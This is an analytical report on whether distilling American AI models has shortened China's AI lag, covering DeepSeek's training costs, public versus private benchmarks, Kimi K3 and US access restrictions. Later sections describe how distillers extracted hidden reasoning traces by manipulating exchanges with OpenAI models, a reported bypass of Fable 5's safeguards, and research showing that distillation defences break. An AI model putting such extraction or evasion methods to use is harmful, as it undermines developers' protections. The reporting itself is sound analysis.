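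DeepSeek could still have trained the specialists on output from American models before using them to train V4. It describes the specialists' fine-tuning examples as high-quality and specific to each domain, but doesn't say who or what wrote them. It also doesn't give a source for the agentic data it added towards the end of pretraining. If Claude wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, the skills would have passed through the specialists to the final model. The combining stage therefore isn't evidence for or against unauthorised distillation.

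For tasks with no simple check, DeepSeek has V4 judge attempts against written criteria, and trains it to judge well using a small number of human annotations. This design would fit Lambert's guess that DeepSeek was training its own grader on Claude's grades, but it would also work without Claude, and DeepSeek doesn't mention any outside grader.

### Why flagship reports name fewer teachers

DeepSeek does not name an outside teacher model in its descriptions of V4's pretraining data and fine-tuning. Like the companies' silence about the US advisory, this isn't much evidence either way, because naming Claude would mean admitting in writing that DeepSeek had breached Anthropic's terms.

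DeepSeek seems to have left out other awkward details. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that DeepSeek named the chips it used to train V3 but not those it used for V4, which US officials say were smuggled. *Nature*'s reviewers could press DeepSeek about OpenAI's text when they reviewed the R1 paper, but nobody could require an answer from DeepSeek before it published the V4 report.

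Nvidia, by contrast, listed the Chinese teacher models for each of Nemotron's skills, because the models' licences allowed it. The difference in openness partly reflects what each company is permitted to do, and doesn't show that one distils more than another.

Researchers working on small models have had less reason to be careful about what they disclose. Their models don't seriously compete with Claude or GPT, and other researchers expect them to explain where their data came from. The published cases therefore probably include too many small student models and old teacher models, and too few of the uses that would matter most to a leading developer. The largest student model in the cases Reuters describes, from the Shanghai Jiao Tong study of o1, had 72 billion parameters. Fear of sanctions may skew the sample further, because researchers who still use American models now have a reason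 to stop naming them.

Military work is an exception to this caution. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, found military researchers training small specialised models on OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, based on dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026, also describes models built partly this way in military and public security use. This could matter more to a security agency than the national lag, because a small model that is good at one military task can be useful even if it scores far below the frontier and does not appear on Epoch's chart.

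## What DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost leaves out

DeepSeek has published more about what its models cost to train than about where their fine-tuning data came from. It reported that V3 cost about $5.6 million to train, which looked very low beside American budgets. People have attributed the low figure to clever engineering, to incomplete accounting, or to DeepSeek getting much of the model's ability from American models. If the last explanation were the main one, the low cost would be evidence that distillation greatly shortens China's lag.

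### One training run at $2 an hour

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the training cost by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Share |
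|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 95.6% |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** | |

Post-training here means supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining took about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek wrote that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation, researchers retrain a model without one component to see what it contributed.) The total counts only chip time, so it also leaves out wages and payments for data. It is the rental cost of one successful run, and DeepSeek never presented it as the cost of developing V3.

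In September 2025 DeepSeek published a training cost for R1, the first it had released for that model, according to CTV News. The total was $294,000, made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 itself. Gibney points out that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The total also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, which *DeepSeek-R1* mentions without giving their cost.

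### What DeepSeek spent altogether

The best-known outside estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history at well over $500 million. It estimates that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800 and H100, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate.

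These numbers come from SemiAnalysis's own model, not from DeepSeek's accounts. Patel and colleagues itemised only about 20,000 of the 50,000 chips and described many more as on order, so it's unclear how many DeepSeek could use when it trained V3. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which used some for trading.

The $1.6 billion is almost 300 times the V3 figure, but the two aren't comparable, because servers last for years and DeepSeek also used them for other models, for experiments and for serving customers. It is fairer to compare the cost of a final training run with the cost of all the research computing behind it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs made up less than half of that spending. If DeepSeek followed the same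 pattern, the research computing behind V3 cost more than twice the published figure, or at least $11 million.

Some of that research was for earlier models. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a conversation in much less memory. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's V2 already used this technique. It took several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues, and V3's reported training cost includes none of that work.

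Patel and colleagues were probably wrong to suspect that DeepSeek withheld R1's computing figures because they would reveal more chips than it admitted to having. DeepSeek later reported using 512 H800s for less than 12 days for R1. That is its own account, but MiniMax reported computing on a similar scale for its M1 model. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), MiniMax reported spending $530,000 on reinforcement learning for M1, using 512 H800s for three weeks.

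### Whether the run itself was suspiciously cheap

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only part of itself at a time. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

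This works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip over the reported pretraining time, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a well-run cluster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to the 2.8 million reported. The University of Virginia calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on the chips DeepSeek named, but couldn't confirm that DeepSeek had used them.

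Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11.1 times as many as V3 took, on a similar amount of text. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 10.9 times as many as V3, which uses only some of its parameters. This difference in design accounts for nearly all of the gap in GPU-hours. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster, but moving data between V3's many parts probably offset some of the gain.

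American companies have reported similar totals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. That model is smaller than V3 and came out eight months later, but this still suggests that a cheap final run needs no special explanation.

### The price of 1.5 million answers

In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The figure does omit all data costs, including any from distillation, but how large could the distillation cost be?

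DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. Suppose that, contrary to its own account, it had bought every one from GPT-4o. From August 2024, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs* (2024). DeepSeek hasn't given an average length for V3's examples, but the general-purpose ones it used for R1 averaged about 1,420 tokens. At that length, the answers would have cost

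1,500,000 × 1,420 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $21,300.

The questions would have added less than $1,000 if they averaged 200 tokens each.

The answers might have been longer or more expensive per token. Examples in R1's full fine-tuning set averaged 5,355 tokens, including reasoning. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, judging by the half-price rate in LLM Reference's *Models on OpenAI Batch API*. DeepSeek might also have bought several answers for each one it kept.

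| Assumptions | Output tokens | Cost | Compared with $5.576 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers from GPT-4o | 2.1 billion | $21,300 | 0.4% |
| Long answers from GPT-4o | 8.0 billion | $80,000 | 1.4% |
| Long answers from GPT-4 | 8.0 billion | $482,000 | 8.6% |
| Long answers from GPT-4, one in ten kept | 80 billion | $4.8 million | 86% |

The last row comes close to the cost of the whole run, but the purchase it describes is unlikely. GPT-4 was older than GPT-4o, cost six times as much and rarely wrote answers that long. With GPT-4o as the teacher, buying ten answers for every one kept would have cost about $800,000. A buyer willing to wait up to a day could have paid half that, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*.

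DeepSeek says it used no synthetic text in pretraining. If it had used a lot of distilled text there, that text could have cost more than the training run. One per cent of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have cost $1.5 million from GPT-4o, and ten per cent $15 million. The agencies describe "billions of tokens" for all six companies together, and GPT-4o's price was $10,000 per billion.

### What "true cost" could mean

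The agencies may have meant the cost of producing similar data without a teacher, which could be far higher than the price DeepSeek paid. The University of Virginia says that training a good model without distillation requires expensive work by human annotators. As a hypothetical, if people earning $30 an hour took an hour to write each example, 1.5 million examples would cost $45 million and occupy 750 people for a year. If a developer's own model drafted the examples and people spent five minutes checking each one, the cost would fall to $3.75 million. Either figure is many times the $21,300 that using GPT-4o might have cost, although a careful buyer would also have to check GPT-4o's answers.

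DeepSeek describes using the cheaper of those two methods. An earlier model, V2.5, wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. For maths, code and logic, the answers came from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". These were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models to combine R1's reasoning with a clearer style, then trained V3 on the best of their answers.

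In DeepSeek's tests on V2.5, training on data from the specialists raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 83.2% and on LiveCodeBench from 31.1% to 37.4%. Its answers to the maths problems also became about twice as long. So distillation from DeepSeek's own model did contribute to V3.

V3's reported training cost also seems to omit the cost of training its teacher, an internal R1 model that DeepSeek has openly described. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours to train, about 20 times as many as all of V3's post-training. If the internal R1 model took a similar amount, the omitted cost would be roughly $200,000, almost ten times what short answers from GPT-4o would have cost.

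Once DeepSeek had a reasoning model, it could make its own training data cheaply. It spent $10,000 on computing to create R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples, which contain about 4.3 billion tokens. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, less than a quarter of GPT-4o's price. A developer that already has a good model for maths and code therefore has little financial reason to buy such answers from an outside model, unless they are better than its own. An outside model would save more on writing and general assistance, where software can't check the answers.

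"True cost" could also include what an American company spent to develop the teacher model. Patel and colleagues say Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that Anthropic needed billions more for experiments, data and staff. A customer who buys a few billion tokens covers very little of that spending. American companies can fairly complain about this, but it would be odd to add their development costs to V3's training cost, since nobody adds DeepSeek's spending on R1 to the cost of the Nvidia models trained on its outputs.

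### Engineering, accounting and distillation

Most of the gap between $5.6 million and the billions that American companies raise comes from comparing the cost of a single training run with the funding of a whole business. Engineering explains most of the difference in cost between V3 and a comparable run such as Llama's. Distillation from American models explains very little of the published figure, since better fine-tuning data doesn't reduce the GPU-hours already spent on pretraining, and post-training accounted for only $10,000 of V3's total.

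Distillation could also have lowered the cost indirectly. If a teacher's answers improve the finished model, its developer can reach a given score with a smaller or less thoroughly trained base model. But V3 was already strong before fine-tuning. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model scored 61.6% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 49.0% for Llama's, and 65.2% on HumanEval, compared with 54.9%. Fine-tuning data can't have contributed to those scores, though text on the web generated by OpenAI's models may have.

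Distillation may also have reduced costs that DeepSeek didn't publish, such as annotators' wages and failed experiments. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that China's apparent efficiency clearly "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of Chinese AI development as a whole, but the essay relies mainly on evidence of access to American models, much of it from after V3's release.

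### Cheap and late

Part of V3's low training cost may be a result of the lag, so the low cost doesn't imply that the lag is short. V3 beat GPT-4o, which was seven months older. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 4^(7/12), or about 2.2, in seven months. A developer with typical methods and no teacher model could therefore match GPT-4o seven months later with less than half the computing.

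Followers should also spend less on experiments, because they can see which ideas worked for others. Final training runs should therefore make up a larger share of their research computing. Epoch AI found a higher share at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and its sample of three companies is too small to show whether the pattern holds.

The price of distilled data also doesn't indicate how much time it saves. A $21,300 purchase would be a tiny fraction of V3's reported training cost, but it could replace work that would take hundreds of people a year. It could also save almost no time, if R1 and a team of annotators could produce equally good examples in a few weeks. The lag depends on which case is closer to the truth, and DeepSeek's cost figures are consistent with both.

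## Whether distilled models score better on benchmarks than they perform

If distillation raises a model's benchmark scores more than its general ability, China's true lag is longer than the measured one. Users would notice the difference mainly on tasks unlike those in the benchmarks.

### How a teacher model could inflate a score

A developer can ask Claude to write and solve thousands of problems like those in a well-known coding benchmark, then train a student model on them. The student does get better at such problems. But people read the benchmark score as a measure of software work in general, and the student may have improved much less at other kinds.

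Test questions can also reach the student through the teacher. If Anthropic trained Claude on web pages that discuss a public maths test, and a developer then asks Claude for 100,000 new maths problems, some may be test questions with the names and numbers changed. Developers often check training data for test questions by searching for long runs of matching words, which can miss reworded ones.

A student model trained only on finished solutions may also get little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose two models each make a mistake in 3% of steps, but the second fixes two thirds of its mistakes. If a single unfixed mistake ruins the answer, the first model will solve 89% of four-step problems and the second 96%. On 40-step tasks, the first will succeed 30% of the time and the second 67%. A benchmark of short questions would therefore make the weaker model look much closer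 to the stronger one than it is on long tasks.

Reinforcement learning reduces this problem, and so does training on full reasoning traces, which include corrections. Interconnects calls Chinese labs' reinforcement learning systems excellent, so the problem is probably smaller for the leading developers than for a company that mostly fine-tunes on bought answers.

Scores can also be inflated without distillation. Test questions and answers posted online end up in training data. Developers can train on tasks that suit the benchmarks they plan to report, and leave out those on which their models do badly. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese labs approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look slightly closer to the frontier than they are, because they need the publicity. The wording of the prompt also affects scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its maths tests and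 found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Held-out benchmarks, whose questions the developer hasn't seen, can reveal inflation from any of these causes. They can't show which cause was responsible.

### Public and private tests of software work

CAISI has run the same Chinese and American models on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified and on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and the result has to pass hidden tests. Most of the scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Those for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini come from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, which reports scores as whole numbers.

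| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, by 7 points on the public test and 34 points on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This implies that GLM-5.2 lags by more than four months on that test. CAISI gives no PortBench scores for earlier American models, so its results don't show the exact lag.

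GPT-5.4 mini, a US model, has almost the same pair of scores as the two Chinese models, so inflated public scores don't appear to be unique to Chinese models. Knowing that a model scored about 74% on SWE-bench Verified was enough to guess its PortBench score, whichever country it came from. Opus 4.8 also falls relative to GPT-5.5, from 6 points ahead on the public test to 17 points behind on the private one.

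Part of the explanation may be that PortBench is harder and better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Distillation could still be involved, even for the American model, since OpenAI may well have distilled GPT-5.4 mini from one of its larger models. The table is consistent with both explanations.

CAISI's other held-out test of DeepSeek V4 was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside companies may have seen. V4 scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 came out 11 weeks before V4, so the lag on this test is at least that long. But on three public maths contests, V4 scored 96% or 97% and beat Opus 4.6 each time.

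However, V4 also did badly on a public test, solving 32% of the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek may have put more effort into maths than into hacking. The contrast between V4's maths scores and its ARC-AGI-2 score could have a similar cause, because the tests require different skills. The software comparison is better evidence of inflated scores, since both tests involve programming.

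### Kimi K3 in Moonshot's table and in other people's

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. The model's documentation, *Kimi K3*, compares it with American models at high reasoning settings. According to scaling01, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then a week old, on 19 of the 35. It lost on most of them to Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. Moonshot's own results therefore imply a lag of little more than a month.

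Other tests give very different lags. Each lag in the table below is the time between K3's release and that of the first American model known to outperform it on that test. The exception is the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, for which scaling01 calculated a range.

| Test | Kimi K3 | American models | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631 | none |
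| AA-Briefcase (private) | 1,543 | Fable 5: 1,574; Opus 4.8: 1,347 | 1.2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | similar to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| ECI | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 158.6 | 4.4 months |
| ExploitBench | 32% | GPT-5.5: 41% | at least 2.7 months |
| FrontierMath | below GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | at least 7 months |

K3's best result came from Code Arena: Frontend, where people compare web pages built by models and choose the one they prefer. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking. People's preferences depend on appearance as well as ability, and the Berkeley team's student models earned high ratings from people without improving on standard benchmarks.

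AA-Briefcase tests models on private, realistic office tasks with thousands of input files, where they must produce spreadsheets, presentations and app mock-ups. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 met 51% of the marking criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If K3's scores on agentic benchmarks came mainly from memorised questions, it shouldn't have come second on this test.

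K3 averaged 83 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, so it can evidently sustain long tasks. But Fable 5 took 67 turns and Sol took 50, and K3 needed nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Someone waiting for the work may therefore find K3 further behind Fable 5 than its rank suggests.

Artificial Analysis tested K3 through Moonshot's own API. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some users' requests to Claude, but nothing suggests that this happened during the test.

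K3 did much worse at hacking and advanced mathematics. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

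The GPT-5.5 score in the table comes from CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.2, and the two reports give slightly different ExploitBench scores for that model, 21% and 24%. The gap between K3 and GPT-5.5 is large enough that this discrepancy probably doesn't matter.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular reports that K3 was the first open-weight model it had tested to solve any challenge in one of its suites, but that K3 solved none in a harder suite.

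The gap was even larger on the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of advanced math problems. K3 got about 39% right, according to The Decoder, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models got close to 90%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, but that wouldn't explain Anthropic's scores.

### Narrow strengths or inflated scores

Moonshot's choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. Among Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, scaling01 counted 12 of agentic work, 12 of vision, eight of coding, and none of hacking or long documents. The remaining three cover reasoning and knowledge, with little serious mathematics. K3 seems to be near the frontier in some of the areas Moonshot reported, but it is much further behind in some Moonshot left out.

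Those areas also match what Moonshot reportedly wanted from Claude. In a February passage quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic said Moonshot's exchanges targeted agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Of the 35 benchmarks, 32 fall within the areas Anthropic listed.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at exploits. This is plausible, since a student model can't easily learn to write exploits from a teacher model that blocks requests for them. CAISI turned off some of the American models' safeguards for its tests, but ordinary customers can't turn them off.

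On that account, distillation gave K3 real abilities in some areas and little in others, which isn't the same as inflating its scores. But customers pay for coding and office work, so Moonshot would probably have concentrated on them even without Claude. That commercial focus could produce the same uneven results.

### Converting inflated points into months

Suppose the ECI overstates a Chinese model's ability by x points and the US frontier gains g points a year. The true lag is then longer than the measured one by

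12 · x / g months.

The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, so if a distilled model's score overstates its performance by 3 points, its actual lag would be about 2.6 months longer than measured (12 × 3 / 14).

This formula assumes that the US record rises in a straight line, but it rises in steps, so the effect of an overstated score on a particular model's lag depends on where that score falls. Epoch AI gives K3 a score of 157.33. If its true level were 3 points lower, at 154.33, it would be within a point of GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and Epoch's matching rule would treat the two as equal. The first model clearly ahead would be GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February 2026, so K3's lag would be 5.3 months instead of 4.4. The overstatements below are hypothetical.

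| Overstatement of K3's score | Added lag, using the formula | K3's lag, using Epoch's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 point | 0.9 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 points | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 5 points | 4.3 months | 7.1 months |

Inflated scores distort the estimated lag only if one country's scores are inflated more than the other's. If K3's score were 5 points too high and American scores were 2 points too high, the formula would add 2.6 months to the lag, the same as if K3's score alone were 3 points too high. The 90% interval for K3's score is about 5 points wide, from 154.74 to 159.70, so measurement error could affect the estimate as much as inflation.

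CAISI's results suggest that the ECI doesn't overstate Chinese models by much. DeepSeek V4 scores 149.24 on the ECI, slightly below the 150.00 of GPT-5, CAISI's closest match for it. GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged similar to GPT-5.2, also scores slightly lower than its counterpart, at 152.02 compared with 153.31.

This check is far from perfect because most of the benchmarks CAISI used for its overall scores are also public, so both measures could be somewhat inflated.

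DeepSeek's own results need a much larger correction. The lag they implied for V4 differs from CAISI's estimate by six months, equivalent to 7 ECI points. A developer's launch table therefore warrants much more suspicion than the lag on Epoch's chart.

### Who runs the private tests

CAISI also has a possible conflict of interest. Its parent agency, NIST, lists representing US interests internationally among its tasks. CAISI has published only a short description of PortBench, so outsiders can't check whether the test suits American models.

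CAISI does publish findings that favour Chinese models, though. In May 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had said in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost as well as performance. CAISI also ran V4 on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty setup is a less likely reason for the poor results.

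Testers outside the US government have also found gaps. The University of Hong Kong's business school found that American models dominated Olympiad-level reasoning, with GPT-5 well ahead. But one Chinese model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, reached the top tier for combining text and images.

Some independent results are more favourable to China. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 88.4%, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5 came third and fourth. Developers have little reason to train for such a specialised test, so tuning probably doesn't explain K2.6's rank.

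Chinese models have also done well on LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit leakage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that they took two places in the benchmark's global ranking in June. The 6% is Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the performance gap that month, down from 9% in May. New questions make memorising harder, but a developer can still train on the same types of task.

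### Whether distillation is the cause

None of these evaluations isolates the effect of distillation, because they compare finished models whose developers also differed in their chips, data, reinforcement learning and choice of benchmarks. A proper experiment would train two copies of one base model to the same score on public benchmarks, one with distillation and one without, and then give both a new test. If distillation inflates scores, the distilled copy should do worse on the new test.

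DeepSeek's January 2025 models allow a rough comparison between a distilled model and its teacher. R1 learned mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned from R1's outputs. Both came out before the AIME 2025 contest that February, so neither can have trained on its problems. In Nvidia's tests, R1 scored 14.8 points lower on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, and the student scored 15.1 points lower.

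The student therefore lost almost exactly as much as its teacher. This is some evidence that distillation doesn't inflate math scores much, although each contest has only 30 problems. The comparison also can't detect inflation that the student inherited from its teacher. If DeepSeek had trained R1 on the 2024 problems, R1's outputs could have passed on that advantage, and both models' scores would have dropped on the new contest.

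Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student had a similar result. After training on fixed teacher outputs, it scored about 12 points lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME, and the difference was still about 12 points after reinforcement learning. These results are weaker evidence because Alibaba published them after the 2025 problems were public. AIME problems are also much shorter than the tasks in PortBench or a simulated network attack, where a student's failure to recover from its own mistakes would hurt its performance most.

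## Whether restricting access has lengthened the lag

If distillation shortens China's lag, Chinese developers should fall further behind when they lose access to American models. American companies have restricted that access in several steps since 2024, so one can compare the lag before and after each step.

### Restrictions since 2024

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI starts blocking API requests from China |
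| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview with hidden reasoning traces; by mid-2026 Anthropic and Google no longer show full traces either |
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, which passes suspected distillation requests to a weaker model |
| 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order |
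| October 2026 | Anthropic reports that new safeguards have greatly reduced distillation |
| November 2026 | OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra almost never reveals its hidden reasoning in tests |

Before September 2025, Anthropic refused to serve companies based in China, and OpenAI's products weren't available there, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But some Chinese companies used Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. The rule Anthropic introduced that month covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives distillation as one of its reasons, along with the risk that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue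 in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

The June 2026 order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. It apparently had nothing to do with distillation. The government gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that it involved a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

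Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies on 26 June. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

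Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the suspension, so a developer distilling Opus 4.8 could carry on. The suspension makes it harder to believe the US agencies' claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic's customers couldn't use Fable 5 for about half of that time.

Fable 5 also has a safeguard against distillation. When its classifiers flag a request as distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead, with a notice to the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Another safeguard made Fable 5 less helpful to people developing frontier language models, and Anthropic didn't tell them at first. Anthropic apologised for hiding this and switched to a visible fallback within days of the launch, according to Willison. The second safeguard could matter to a company like Alibaba, which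 used Claude to help build its training infrastructure.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 probably hinders a leading developer more than one further behind. K3 beats Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot reports, so Moonshot may have little to learn from that model in those areas. For a developer a year behind the frontier, Opus 4.8 would still be a very strong teacher model.

US policy aimed at distillation has so far consisted mostly of warnings and shared information. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of industrial-scale distillation. The government planned to tell American AI companies about the tactics and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. This could improve detection,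 but the memo itself didn't cut off anyone's access.

Some American commentators want the government to go further and penalise the companies, for example through sanctions. Depending on their terms, sanctions could also deprive a company of chips, cloud contracts and customers, which could slow it down even if distillation had contributed nothing to its models.

### What a cut of 90 to 99% removes

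In October 2026 Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The figure seems to refer to reasoning traces in particular, because *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A developer can still gain from Claude's final answers, the grades it gives and the tasks it writes, none of which requires a reasoning trace.

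Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers now pass as ordinary customers, the measured reduction in extraction is larger than the real one.

Even if the figure is accurate, it's hard to say how much worse a student model would perform. In the s1 experiment, cutting the examples by 98% made almost no difference. In the OpenThoughts project, students roughly doubled their AIME 2024 score with about nine times as many examples, though the team had also changed where the questions came from. A developer that lost 90% of its traces might therefore see almost no change in its model's score or see it fall by half, depending partly on how well it chose the examples it could still get.

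OpenAI has reported an even larger improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. OpenAI now checks for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. If a user edits an earlier message, the API also discards the reasoning that followed it.

Those tests can only include attacks that OpenAI has thought of, and distillers have surprised it before. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September began in the first week of July 2026, almost two years after the company started hiding traces. The operators extracted the protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that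 OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this. The date when a company began hiding traces therefore doesn't reliably show when Chinese developers stopped getting them.

Distillers may not need the exact traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most tests of a defence stop once the student has trained on the teacher's text. When they added reinforcement learning after that step, simple methods using data that was then easy to get from APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it leaks enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

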